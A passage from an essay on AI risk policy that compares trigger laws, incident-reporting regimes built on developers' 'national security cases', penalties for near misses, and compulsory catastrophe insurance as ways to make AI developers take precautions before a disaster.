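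So people can hold back before an accident, partly because they expect a law. But these scientists feared a law that public alarm might bring even without a disaster. They also had less to lose than an AI developer does, because their moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment for seven months, before there was much of a biotechnology industry. The NIH could later enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, no leading developer announced that it would.

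### Bringing the penalty forward

Legislators could make the threat work earlier by attaching penalties to something that happens before a disaster. But they would have to pass a law first, which relying on expected law was meant to avoid.

Legislators could pass a severe law now that would take effect only after a defined event. Several American states passed abortion bans that would apply if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, as it did in 2022. With a similar trigger law for AI, developers would not have to guess what Congress might do, and most of the delay would be removed. If the law raised the hypothetical developer's estimate of *q*, the chance of a $50 billion law after an accident, from 50% to 95%, the value of a precaution would rise from $25 million to $47.5 million. Legislators might also find it easier to vote for costs that may never arise.

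The law's trigger would be hard to define, as the dispute over whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers internal tests suggests. A law triggered by 50 deaths would give developers little extra reason to prevent an accident that could kill at most 40. A law triggered by any disaster would do nothing about one that nobody survives. A dangerous capability or a serious near miss would be a better trigger. A later Congress could also repeal the law under industry pressure.

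Regulators can respond to near misses only if they hear about them. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier system. The document would argue that the system does not pose a threat such as helping an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

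This would let all developers learn from one company's failure, much as a proper warning after the Davis-Besse incident might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Ortega models the scheme on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. But a developer that writes its own national security case has a reason to make vague claims that no event could clearly weaken. The scheme also covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although Ortega says developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

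A government could go further and make developers pay for near misses. If one near miss in a hundred turned into a disaster, a $500 million penalty for each near miss would have the same expected cost as a $50 billion penalty for each disaster. The company at fault would pay before a disaster happened, and a large developer could afford the penalty, so the judgment-proof problem would mostly disappear. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes a related proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which would let courts award punitive damages when a case of limited harm shows that the developer had risked a far larger one.

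But nobody knows whether the ratio is one in a hundred or one in a million. Courts also usually require a plaintiff who has suffered some harm. Large penalties would also encourage developers to hide their near misses. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could similarly impose small penalties for near misses that developers report and much larger ones for those they conceal.

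Compulsory insurance would turn a rare loss into a yearly premium. Suppose a law required each developer to carry $20 billion of cover, and an insurer thought there was a 1% chance each year of having to pay all of it. The premium would be at least $200 million a year. A developer that could prove it had halved the risk would save $100 million a year, before any disaster happened.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout thinks insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes undercharged to win business or encouraged box-ticking. He wants a mandate that focuses on catastrophic risks and prohibits "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, which would let a developer pay the premium to itself.

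An insurer would have no reason to charge for a catastrophe that left nobody to make a claim, so the premium would reflect only disasters that people survive. Tan's proposed deposit avoids this problem because a developer could forfeit it before any disaster.
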